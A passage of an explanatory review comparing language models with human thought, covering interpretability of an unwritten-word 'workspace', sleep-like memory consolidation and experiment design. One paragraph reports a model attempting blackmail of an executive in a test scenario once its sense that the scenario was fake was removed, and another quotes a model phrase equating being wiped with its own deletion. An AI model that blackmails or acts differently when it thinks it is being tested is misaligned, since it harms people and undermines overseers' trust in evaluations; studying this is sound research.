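The model could hold two concepts in mind with little interference, but holding a concept and doing silent arithmetic interfered with each other. When it concentrated on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying, words for both often appeared at the same token, about as often as expected by chance. When it concentrated on fruit and also solved 3² − 2, the two almost never shared a token. The answer to the sum reached the top five in the lens at some point in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only silent task, and in 72 per cent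 when the model also had to hold the concept.

### Reasoning with unwritten words

Replacing the model's pattern for "spider" with its pattern for "ant" changed its answer to the question about webs from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, the same method produced the answer that matched the new word in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". It also makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen if the pattern for "spider" already contained something of "8".

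Here too, a small part of the activations had most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues derived a separate representation of each intermediate step from the model's average activations over texts that implied it, and again split it into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part explained about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space constant.

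An unwritten word can also be one the model plans to write later. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line, "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

If the J-space is a general workspace, the same unwritten word should serve many different purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. At normal strength, similar swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Swaps usually failed when the original word had been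 only weakly present in the lens. The model may represent small numbers in a form that the lens does not match, or may not use the J-space for them. The evidence for flexible use is therefore strong for countries but weak for some other subjects.

### What fails without the J-space

Models can do some tasks using information that doesn't pass through the J-space. In one experiment, a model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that interrupted the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

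Another test used line length. To continue a passage with regular line breaks, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers did not change where it broke the line. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, it answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65.

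Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-space patterns at every position, across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and finding an answer in a passage. On summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

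On school maths problems, removing the J-space harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that a model can write down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

The division between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't is less clear than the theory suggests. Performance fell on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions that also test stored facts. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks where performance holds up as automatic, but they admit they cannot predict which tasks these will be. If "automatic" just means "does not need the J-space", the claim that automatic tasks do not need it is true by definition.

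Removing the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. It had the same effect on the model's descriptions of another person's feelings, so the result concerns a style of description and is not evidence that the model had been reporting its own experiences.

Words a model does not write can affect its actions as well as its answers. In a test scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed words of this kind from the model's internal representations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Without this change, the model had often written in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so it did not always leave this suspicion unwritten.

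### The global workspace comparison and its critics

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory in the 1980s. It holds that the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously, and that people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that all the systems can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, together with Jean-Pierre Changeux, proposed how neurons could do this. They examined the J-space in a commentary written at Anthropic's invitation.

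Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark because it makes their theory testable in a system that researchers can take apart. They see parallels with their theory in the J-space's links to what the model reports, its limited capacity, its use by many parts of the network and its absence from routine tasks. Many components of the model read from and write to J-space patterns unusually strongly. Gurnee and colleagues identified the one per cent of attention heads that best passed these patterns between positions. When they switched those heads off, the model reported an inserted thought 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Switching off random heads did not reduce the rate.

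In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence that information enters the model's workspace suddenly, as it does in people, in an all-or-nothing process the theory calls ignition. Gurnee and colleagues responded with an experiment in which they blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, the activations usually settled on one country and switched abruptly to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts were too many for a workspace. The later tests with lists partly resolved this objection, but the two researchers still consider it unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

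Another difference is that the brain's workspace keeps its contents active through loops between regions, whereas information in a model passes through the layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache accept that a long series of layers may partly serve the function of a loop, and that a model can also take its own written words back as input. They add that the J-space is not a separate set of units, since its patterns use the same units as the processing they compare to unconscious processing. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

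Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as its entering the workspace, but they advise caution about parallels with the human mind.

### Limits and replications

The lens is an imperfect measure of the J-space. It has one pattern per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as "black", and some of its lists make no sense. It detects almost nothing in the first third of the layers, either because nothing reportable is there yet or because it can't read those layers. A listed word is also easy to misinterpret. "Fictional" could mean that the model represents the conversation as a possible test, or that the conversation is about a novel.

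Most of the experiments used closed Claude models, which outsiders can't examine, but the researchers have released their code, and an online demonstration applies the lens to open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so part of the pattern is not peculiar to Claude. Li and colleagues had earlier used a simpler lens to find the unwritten middle step in two-step questions, and they changed the answer by altering that step. Researchers don't yet know how the J-space varies with a model's size, or when in training it develops.

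### How close this comes to inner speech

J-space words are the closest candidate for inner speech in a language model. They are silent, the model can report them, and they contribute to its answers. An instruction can make them appear while the model does another task. Removing them damages the model's reasoning but leaves its writing fluent, much as Vygotsky's account would suggest for a tool of thought. The "nine" that appears before "seven" plays a similar role to the silently repeated "six" in Munroe's example.

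But the lens produces a list of words, not a sentence. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" can all be active without the list showing how they relate. Human inner speech is often fragmentary too, so single words are not enough to rule out the comparison. The lack of sentences is also partly due to the method. Gurnee and colleagues used two additional trained models to extract short phrases from Haiku 4.5's activations. At the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The additional models write these phrases, so the grammar may come from them.

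A bigger difference is that a person's silent words can each prompt the next for as long as the person goes on thinking, while a model has a limited number of layers for its unwritten steps. Steps such as 21, 42 and 49 follow one another through the layers at a single position. Computation for the next token starts again at the first layer, though attention gives it access to activations from earlier positions. A model that needs a longer chain of thought has to write some of it down.

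The words also behave more like labels for concepts than like speech. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English "big" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing "big" with "long" made the model give the Chinese word for "long". Inner speech is in a particular language, and people who rehearse words silently are affected by how those words sound. Nobody has shown that J-space words have anything like a sound. The lens detects only activations that lead to words, so it could not have found wordless thoughts.

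## Do models consolidate what they have recently read?

An ordinary chat model does not consolidate what it reads, because a conversation does not change its weights. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

Developers can add a step that runs when the model is not answering anyone, and many of them call it sleep or dreaming. It can rewrite notes saved between sessions, refine a compact internal state while the model works through a long text, or change the weights. Only changing the weights gives the model knowledge that no longer depends on a stored text or state.

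### Notes rewritten between sessions

Software that saves notes during a conversation usually just adds them to a list. After some weeks, the list may contain one note that a user lives in Leeds and another that she has moved to Cardiff. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that tidies such lists offline, in a stage it calls dreaming. For each recent note, the system gathers the existing notes about the same person or thing and merges those that repeat or contradict each other. Each merged note links to the records it came from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this kind of process to REM sleep and recommends that the software propose its changes before making them, so that people can check them.

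*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) divides the work between a fast learner and a slow one, as the 1995 theory of the hippocampus and neocortex does. The fast learner is a simple writer that takes notes from each session without looking at older notes. After every few sessions, the slow learner, a model trained to consolidate the notes, rewrites a whole region of them, and anything it leaves out is no longer used.

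These systems resemble human memory mainly in their timing. The process changes a text file, and if someone deletes the file, the model retains none of its contents. Rewriting the file can also do harm. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of storing an AI agent's past experience for later tasks.

| How the software kept the experience | Score |
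|---|---|
| Rewriting existing notes | 43.2 |
| Adding notes only, with the old notes in view | 50.0 |
| Adding and deleting notes, but never editing them | 64.0 |
| Adding notes only, with the old notes hidden | 70.0 |
| Keeping the raw records, with no consolidation | 76.6 |

In the clearest case, the agent became worse at the problems its notes came from. Each update started from the previous one, so small mistakes in summarising built up. In the 1995 theory, the hippocampus avoids this by replaying the original memory each time. Raw records take up more space, though, so a developer may still accept some loss to keep notes short.

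### Extra passes before the text disappears

Despite its similar title, *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), from May, describes a different method from that of Behrouz and colleagues. It uses hybrid models, which combine attention with layers that keep a state of fixed size. Researchers call this state fast weights, because the model uses it much like its weights but changes it while reading. In a simple version, each token changes the state S as follows:

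S(new) = α × S(old) + β × v × kᵀ

Here k is a list of numbers that works as a label, v is the content to store under it, α sets how much of the old state remains and β sets how much new content enters. The model looks something up by multiplying S by a query that resembles its label. Suppose Anna's age, 30, has the label (1, 0) and Ben's age, 40, has the label (0, 1). With α and β close to 1, S is about (30, 40), and the query (0, 1) returns 40. S stays the same size however many people the text mentions, so labels eventually overlap and lookups return a mix of their contents.

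When the context window fills up, the model stops taking in new text and makes N passes over the window, updating S each time. The software then clears the key-value cache. Later, the model answers questions from S in a single pass, without written reasoning. Training adjusts the ordinary weights to improve these answers, so the model learns how to use the extra passes. With N = 1, the model is an ordinary hybrid.

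One test used Rule 110, a procedure that repeatedly updates a row of 0s and 1s, with each new digit depending on the old digit and its two neighbours. The model read four rows of 24 digits and lost each row from its window before reading the next. It then had to give the first digit each row would have after a set number of steps. The one-pass hybrid got worse as the number of steps rose, although the amount to remember stayed the same, so it was limited by computation rather than storage. At 32 steps, it got all four digits right about 10 per cent of the time, close to the 6 per cent or so expected from guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20 per cent, and three or four raised it to more than 30.

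In another test, the model had to combine separate facts. It read a shuffled list of links, such as "b → a", that formed a circle of up to 75 items and spanned four context windows. Once all the links had left its context, it had to name the item a given number of links after another. With one pass, the model made little progress on questions of four or more links. With two passes, it stalled at eight links, and only the four-pass model began to improve at sixteen.

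Lee and colleagues also adapted two pretrained models to arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Operations needed | One pass | More passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron 2B (six passes) | 6 | 74.2 | 81.2 |
| Jet-Nemotron 2B (six passes) | 8 | 35.1 | 38.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B (four passes) | 6 | 41.9 | 61.5 |
| Ouro 1.4B (four passes) | 8 | 21.0 | 27.2 |

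In these tests, the question came before the problem, so the model could select what to keep. It could not do this in the test with links, because it read the links before it knew the question.

These models do better after going over old text, and the gain remains once that text is removed. But in training S starts at zero for every new sequence, so it does not build up knowledge across many texts as human long-term memory does. The models also practised on questions about distant links, whereas the volunteers in Ellenbogen's experiment learned only neighbouring pairs. The comparison holds the amount of training text equal but not the amount of computation, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes. It therefore shows that a model can usefully do the work before it needs the answer, but not that this is better than using the same computation in some other way.

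### Extra passes over text that stays

A November 2026 study, *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues), comes closer to a fair comparison. It applies the method to ordinary transformers and keeps the full text in the context window. After every 256 tokens, the model goes over them again, up to three more times, and refines its key-value cache. In these extra passes each token can draw on later tokens in the same stretch, which is impossible when the model reads in order. A learned gate then decides how much of the old cache to keep:

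K = α × K(old) + (1 − α) × K(new)

The researchers trained models of up to 1.2 billion weights and tested them on computer code from projects begun after the training data was collected. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A model that made two passes in total matched the loss of an ordinary model given about 16,000 tokens of preceding text, while using 2.10 times less text. With four passes it needed 2.39 times less, or roughly 6,700 tokens. The models with extra passes also learned more from examples in the prompt, such as examples showing that "foo" meant a negative film review and "bar" a positive one.

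At the start of a text, these models did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Their advantage jumped after each set of extra passes and then shrank until the next. The November study's team suspects that the passes prepare useful information for upcoming tokens. If so, they are closer to planning ahead than to preserving what the model has read.

Training with N passes takes about N times as much computation, which could account for part of the gain. To check, the team compared their sleep models with looped models, which also run N passes, but for every token they write. The looped models took about as much computation to train and reached a similar loss, although the sleep models overtook them late in long texts. With four passes, the looped models took about 3.7 times as long to write. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra computation, and doing it offline mainly saves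 time when the model writes. The study does not test whether the model would remember anything without the text, because the text always remains available to it.

### Learning what to ignore

*Learning to Forget* addresses the problem in Wang and Sun's streams, in which outdated values interfere with the latest one. Its system, SleepGate, marks an entry in the key-value cache as outdated when a later entry resembles it closely. A small network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the system adds

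b = 5 × log(r)

to that entry's attention score. An entry with r = 0.01 gets about −23, which leaves it with almost no attention.

The test used a transformer with fewer than a million weights, trained from scratch on artificial streams. SleepGate returned the latest value 97 to 99.5 per cent of the time when a stream held 2 to 10 values, but only 73.5 per cent of the time with 15 values and 16.5 per cent with 30. With 30 values, it returned an outdated value 62 per cent of the time. Five other ways of managing the cache never scored above 18 per cent.

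This large gap is weak evidence about forgetting, because SleepGate scored 82.5 per cent and the ordinary cache 8 per cent even with a single value, when there was nothing to forget. The comparison models had not learned to look up a value at all in the 45 rounds of training that every method received, and SleepGate had also received labels showing which entries were outdated. Large pretrained models, by contrast, handle a few updates almost perfectly. The tested version of SleepGate also only reduced attention to old entries. It left out the step that most resembles consolidation, which merges related entries into a summary.

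### Moving knowledge into the weights

Behrouz and colleagues change the weights themselves. Their model has several blocks of weights that learn at different speeds. One might update every 1,000 steps, the next every 5,000 and the slowest every 10,000. Before a fast block changes, the model goes through a consolidation stage, which they compare to deep sleep:

1. The software calculates the fast block's next change but does not apply it.
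2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
3. The current model generates text, and a copy that already has the change practises until its predictions match the current model's. Only the new weights can change during this practice, so they have to take over what the fast block is about to lose. The copy also earns a reward for continuing the current model's text in the same way.
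4. The software applies the change and clears the extra weights that the fast block had gained in earlier rounds.

Behrouz and colleagues compare the next stage, dreaming, to REM sleep. The model reads a passage and writes several training texts about it, with some unrelated weights switched on at random to mix in other knowledge. The software keeps the texts that score highest on a measure of how much they would change the model, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A text earns a reward if the copy trained on it does better on a test. The passage and the test both come from outside the model, although Behrouz and colleagues describe sleep as a time with little or no outside input.

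Behrouz and colleagues tested what the model retained by asking it questions about passages it could no longer see. They did this after training it on one passage at a time and after training it on 200 together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
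| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training text | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

The model retained some information from the passages after they were removed, though it still answered more than half the questions incorrectly. Most of the improvement came from the texts it wrote for itself. Adding the consolidation stage alone to ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by two to four points, and the full method scored two to three points higher than SEAL.

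The consolidation stage did more to prevent forgetting. In one test, models learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages that were not in their training data. A model that relied on examples in its context window did much worse after learning both than after learning one, and ordinary fine-tuning made models forget at least one of the languages. A version with three consolidation levels did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. This method freezes the old weights and stores the new knowledge separately, whereas the 1995 theory relies on mixing old and new memories to prevent forgetting.

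On a set of abstract puzzles, the sleep method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80 per cent) and SEAL in 29 (72.5 per cent). The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Behrouz and colleagues report that the consolidation stage raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on 2024 competition mathematics from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent, compared with 75.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. A step of fine-tuning is about four times faster than a step of consolidation, but fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores. They give no such timing for the strongest rival method, which scored 76.6 and has a model learn from its own better-informed answers. On the 2025 problems from the same competition, the sleep method scored 69.0, against 68.1 for the untrained model.

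### Training on A over B, then asking about A and C

In people, the clearest sign of consolidation was that they could rank items they had never seen together. Suppose a researcher trains a model on three facts, that A ranks over B, B over C and C over D, and then asks about A and C. One way for the model to learn them is to give each item a number, r, and answer "Is X over Y?" with

r(X) − r(Y)

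where a positive result means yes. If training pushes the result towards 1 for each of the three pairs, the ranks 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit perfectly. A and C then give 3 − 1 = 2, so the model answers correctly about a pair it has never seen, and more decisively than about its neighbours. Alternatively, it could store each pair separately. It would then have an answer for A and B but none for A and C, and would have to guess.

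The training facts fit both solutions. They don't imply that A ranks over C, because the relation could be circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. The model's answer therefore shows which solution its training favours, not whether it can reason.

A and C also make a poor test pair, because A never loses. Ellenbogen's questions left out the items at either end of the order. With four items, the only pair without A or D is B and C, which the model has already seen, so a fair test needs at least five items.

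Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, ran such a test on small transformers, with seven items shown as pictures of handwritten characters. In one version the ranking never changed, so the network could store it in its weights. After training only on neighbouring pairs, it did better than chance on all the others. It was more accurate when the two items were further apart in the ranking, and especially accurate when one of them was at either end. People and monkeys show the same two patterns.

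In the other version, the items and their ranking changed for every question, and the context window contained the neighbouring pairs. The network answered correctly about those pairs but did not infer the ranking of the others. Among the other pairs, it beat chance only on those with an item from the top or bottom of the ranking. Its attention had learned to find the matching pair in the text and copy the answer, which could not work for a pair that was not there. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in training, the network learned to infer them, but without the human-like effect of distance.

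These results suggest that moving pairs from context into weights can produce new inferences. But the network that learned the pairs in its weights made these inferences after ordinary training, with no offline period, so finding them after a sleep method would not by itself be evidence for sleep.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the context

Large pretrained models often draw more inferences from facts in their context window than from facts in their weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning the model on them or by placing them in its context window.

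Some facts were comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test was whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to its opposite. Others were pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The model did better on both kinds with the facts in its context than after fine-tuning on them. The gap was largest for invented celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave a name before a description, the model almost never found the name from the description, but it was almost always right with the same sentences in its context.

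The small networks and Gemini had different things to learn, which may explain their opposite results. The networks saw the same few pairs thousands of times, in both orders, so their training included the reversal that Gemini failed at. Gemini had to learn many separate sentences and then use them in a form it had not practised. It did somewhat better at reversals when the facts belonged to a hierarchy of animals and their properties, where other facts could lead it to the answer.

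Geerts and colleagues also tested seven large models on rankings that matched common knowledge, such as whales being larger than goldfish, and rankings that contradicted it. The models did better with the familiar rankings, which they attribute to knowledge in the weights. But a model may have already learned that whales are larger than goldfish and not need to infer it. Telling the models to imagine the items on a number line helped more than telling them to imagine a circle, mainly with unfamiliar rankings, in every model except the smallest.

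Lampinen and colleagues put the training facts in a model's context window and asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that followed from them. They then fine-tuned on these texts as well as on the originals. The resulting model did much better on the tests than one fine-tuned on the originals alone, and in many cases better than the model with the facts in its context. This method closely resembles the dreaming procedure of Behrouz and colleagues but needs no reward from test questions. It is also the nearest match to the finding that people gain inferences without being given new facts, since everything the model adds comes from what it was given.

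### How the methods compare with human consolidation

| Method | Gains without new text? | Works after the text has gone? | New inferences? | Effect on older knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten notes | Sometimes, but repeated rewriting can do harm | Only while the notes remain | Those the model writes into the notes or draws on reading them | Details disappear |
| Extra passes, then a cleared cache | Yes | Yes, for the rest of that text | Yes, after practice on similar questions | The state starts empty each time |
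| Extra passes over text that stays | Yes | No test | Faster learning from examples | The text remains available |
| SleepGate | Yes, but against weak rivals | No test | No test | Suppresses outdated values on purpose |
| Transfer to weights, with dreaming | Yes, with rewards from test questions | Yes | No ranking test | Protects one new language from the next |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own inferences | Yes | Yes | Yes, including reversals | Not the aim of the study |

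The last two rows come closest to human consolidation, but neither shows the full pattern, in which one offline period improves inference, leaves a memory that outlasts its source and reduces later forgetting.

### Sleep or extra computation

*Why the Brain Consolidates* (2026) argues that offline processing achieves something that ordinary learning cannot. The researchers trained image-recognition networks on handwritten digits. Networks that replayed their experience offline were accurate and performed about as well on new digits as on familiar ones. Networks that learned in a single pass had to trade one of these advantages for the other, however strongly the researchers applied two standard techniques against overfitting. But the offline networks also did more processing, so the result does not show whether the benefit came from being offline or from the extra processing.

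Sleep may help people partly by keeping new experiences out, but this is no advantage to a deployed model with fixed weights. A developer can also train one copy of a model while another answers users, and the November study's extra passes could run while a model waits for a reply. An offline period is convenient for this work, but nothing in these experiments requires the model to be cut off from new input.

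So far, replaying or restating old material, adding computation and adding weights explain the gains without appealing to sleep. The comparison with sleep would be useful if it predicted a result that these ingredients did not. Behrouz and colleagues make one such claim, that consolidating before dreaming protects older knowledge from the changes that dreaming causes. Their experiments remove parts of the method one at a time, which shows that the parts contribute but doesn't test whether their order matters.

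## How can an experiment be designed so that it could refute a comparison?

To test the claim that consolidating before dreaming protects a model's older knowledge, researchers could reverse the two stages, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the model forgets. If it forgot no more than in the original order, the claim would be wrong. The claim that models have working memory can't be tested this way because it fits almost any result. A researcher first has to restate it as a claim about what some part of the model does, then decide in advance which result would count against it.

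### Finding a result that two explanations disagree about

To make a claim testable, a researcher specifies a role, such as using written words to work through a problem, and the pattern of results that should follow from it. The researcher also specifies at least one other explanation for the same answers, then changes something for which the explanations predict different results.

Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, gives 14 recommendations for testing models with psychological tasks. She uses the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of common sense, to show the danger of overlooking a rival explanation. One question describes a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and asks what is too small. By 2020, language models were getting more than 90 per cent of such questions right. But some questions could be answered by word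 association alone. For example, a model that links "racecar" with "fast" can tell what was going so fast when a racecar passed a school bus. Elazar and colleagues later deleted the parts of the sentences that a reader needs to find the answer, such as the words "trophy" and "suitcase". This should have left models guessing, but they still beat chance.

A test of memory or inner speech can include the same control. When the researcher removes the facts that the answer depends on, accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the model can get the answer from something else in the question.

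Ivanova also advises against famous test questions, even with a word or two changed, because a model may have memorised them. Invented names and facts avoid this problem. If a program or another model writes the questions, someone has to check them, since a large set of faulty questions may measure nothing.

### Making sure the model does the task

A model may fail because it is doing a different task, which is why Hu and Lewis made models name the letters they were comparing. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, took similar care when they gave models two tasks at once. They put sums between the words of sentences, one of which began "The 2 cocktail + blended 3", and asked about each sentence's meaning. Some sentences were implausible, such as one in which the cocktail blended the bartender. People under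 cognitive load are more likely to read such a sentence as its plausible version, and Emura and Sugawara tested whether models do the same.

Each model read the sentences without sums, with sums to ignore and with sums to solve. Emura and Sugawara kept only models that answered at least 70 per cent of the questions about implausible sentences correctly without sums, and got at least 80 per cent of the easiest sums right when doing both tasks. They also discarded every trial with a wrong sum, because a model could otherwise maintain its reading accuracy by skipping the arithmetic.

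GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to misread implausible sentences more often when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. The other four models did about as badly in both cases. Without the condition in which models could ignore the sums, the extra task would have seemed to cause the errors in all seven models, when in four of them the presence of the sums was enough to cause them.

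### What to vary and what to record

Models can react to details of a prompt that a person would hardly notice, including punctuation and capital letters, so an experiment needs more than one set of instructions. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, built tools for collecting responses more reliably and used them to replicate five classic experiments.

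The reasoning setting can change a result too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared models with written reasoning on and off in tasks that involve the letters of a word. Qwen3.6 27B did better with reasoning off when it had one worked example, while Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same either way on four of the tasks. Results may also change because the interface drops reasoning from earlier turns or a company updates a closed model between two runs. Ivanova therefore recommends publishing the prompts and code and reporting the date of the test. Ivanova also argues that basic research should favour open models, because outsiders can't check what a closed model learned in training or be sure of testing the same one again.

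Probabilities often contain more information than answers. If a model's probability for the right option falls from 95 to 55 per cent, it still gives the same answer. In *CogBattery*, the confidence models stated in words distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's stated confidence did, but the probabilities of the models' answer tokens did so about as well as people's stated confidence.

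### A complete experiment on inner speech

Suppose a researcher claims that a vision-language model uses words to solve problems the way people use inner speech. The evidence in people comes from blocking their speech while they do another task. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* describes studies in which naming the days of the week aloud made it harder for people to alternate between two tasks, but tapping did not. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* reports a similar result for card sorting. Volunteers who had to keep speaking were more likely to stick to the old rule the first time it changed, but volunteers who listened for tones were not.

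Such a contrast is informative only if the extra tasks are equally hard. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* describes a study in which speaking impaired people's reasoning about someone else's false belief, but a non-verbal task did not. When Dungan and Saxe matched the two extra tasks better for difficulty, both impaired that reasoning to a similar degree.

The experiment crosses two kinds of problem with four kinds of writing. A verbal problem might read:

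"Brenn took over from Osk. Rook took over from Pell. Dax took over from Lume. Osk took over from Tavi. Lume took over from Brenn. Sim took over from Rook. Who has Tavi's old job now? A: Sim. B: Dax. C: Lume. D: Rook."

The answer is Dax, four steps from Tavi. Sim is there so that the model can't simply pick the only person whom nobody has replaced. The picture problem also takes four steps, but uses irregular shapes that are hard to name:

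"The picture shows shapes joined by arrows. Start at the shape with a dot inside and follow four arrows. Which shape at the bottom do you reach, A, B, C or D?"

The number of steps is the same because the main rival explanation is that written reasoning works as a scratch pad. If so, it should help with any problem in which each step depends on the previous result, whether or not the material is verbal.

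After either problem comes one of these instructions:

| What the model writes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning | "Work through the problem in writing, then give the letter." |
| No reasoning | "Give only the letter." |
| Filler | "Write 150 dots, then give the letter." |
| Unrelated text | "Copy the paragraph about bridges, then give the letter." |

The researcher matches the number of dots and the length of the paragraph, in tokens, to the model's own free reasoning on the same problem. The paragraph about bridges appears in the prompt in every condition, so that it can't distract the model in only one. If the model reasons before it replies, the researcher needs to switch that feature off, because "give only the letter" restricts only the visible reply. The researcher should also report how often the model didn't follow the instruction. Dropping those trials could bias the result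 if they are mainly hard problems.

Writing dots is like tapping, since it adds activity without words, and copying is like counting aloud. Dots can raise accuracy themselves, as filler did in the models that Brauer and colleagues tested, so they are not a neutral control. Wang and Reid (*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, 2026) found much less benefit when they padded short reasoning with fluent text that contained no reasoning. In six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 percentage points, and real reasoning of similar length beat it by 2 to 25 points. The experiment therefore needs both dots and a condition with no writing, to separate the effect of extra positions from the effect of useful words.

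Both kinds of problem should start at about the same accuracy. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models the same problems with and without a second task. Adding arithmetic lowered accuracy from 97.2 to 94.3 per cent on multi-step reading questions and from 45.0 to 38.6 per cent on analogies. The drop in percentage points was more than twice as large on the analogies, but errors doubled on the reading questions and rose by only 12 per cent on the analogies. When starting accuracies differ this much, either kind of problem can appear more affected, depending on the measure. In the experiment on inner speech, the researcher can adjust the number of decoy names and shapes until free reasoning gives about 80 per cent accuracy on both.

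This table shows what each explanation predicts, with invented percentages for verbal problems first and picture problems second.

| What the model writes | Words work like inner speech | Scratch pad | Extra positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 |
| No reasoning | 70 / 80 | 70 / 70 | 70 / 70 |
| Filler | 70 / 80 | 70 / 70 | 80 / 80 |
| Unrelated text | 60 / 80 | 70 / 70 | 80 / 80 |

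The test is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the writing depends on the kind of problem. With V for verbal accuracy and P for picture accuracy, it is

I = (V(free) − V(filler)) − (P(free) − P(filler))

If words work like inner speech, I is (80 − 70) − (80 − 80) = 10 points. Under the other two explanations, I is zero. The comparison with inner speech fails if replacing reasoning with dots lowers performance equally on both kinds of problem, lowers it more on the picture problems, or doesn't lower it at all.

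Copying tests the stronger claim that the model also uses words it does not write, and that copying interferes with them. If so, verbal accuracy should be lower with unrelated text than with dots, while picture accuracy should not. An equal fall on both would suggest general distraction. In the J-space experiments, Claude could hold one concept while copying a sentence about something else, which suggests that the prediction about copying may fail even if the one about written words succeeds.

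One pair of tasks can produce a result by luck, so Ivanova recommends testing the same ability in several ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests harder non-verbal tasks. Reasoning in words makes both people and models worse at recognising faces, learning an artificial grammar and learning a concept from examples, so models should do worse on these tasks when they reason freely than when they don't reason at all.

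### How many problems the test needs

To detect a fall from 80 to 70 per cent using different problems in the two conditions, the number needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

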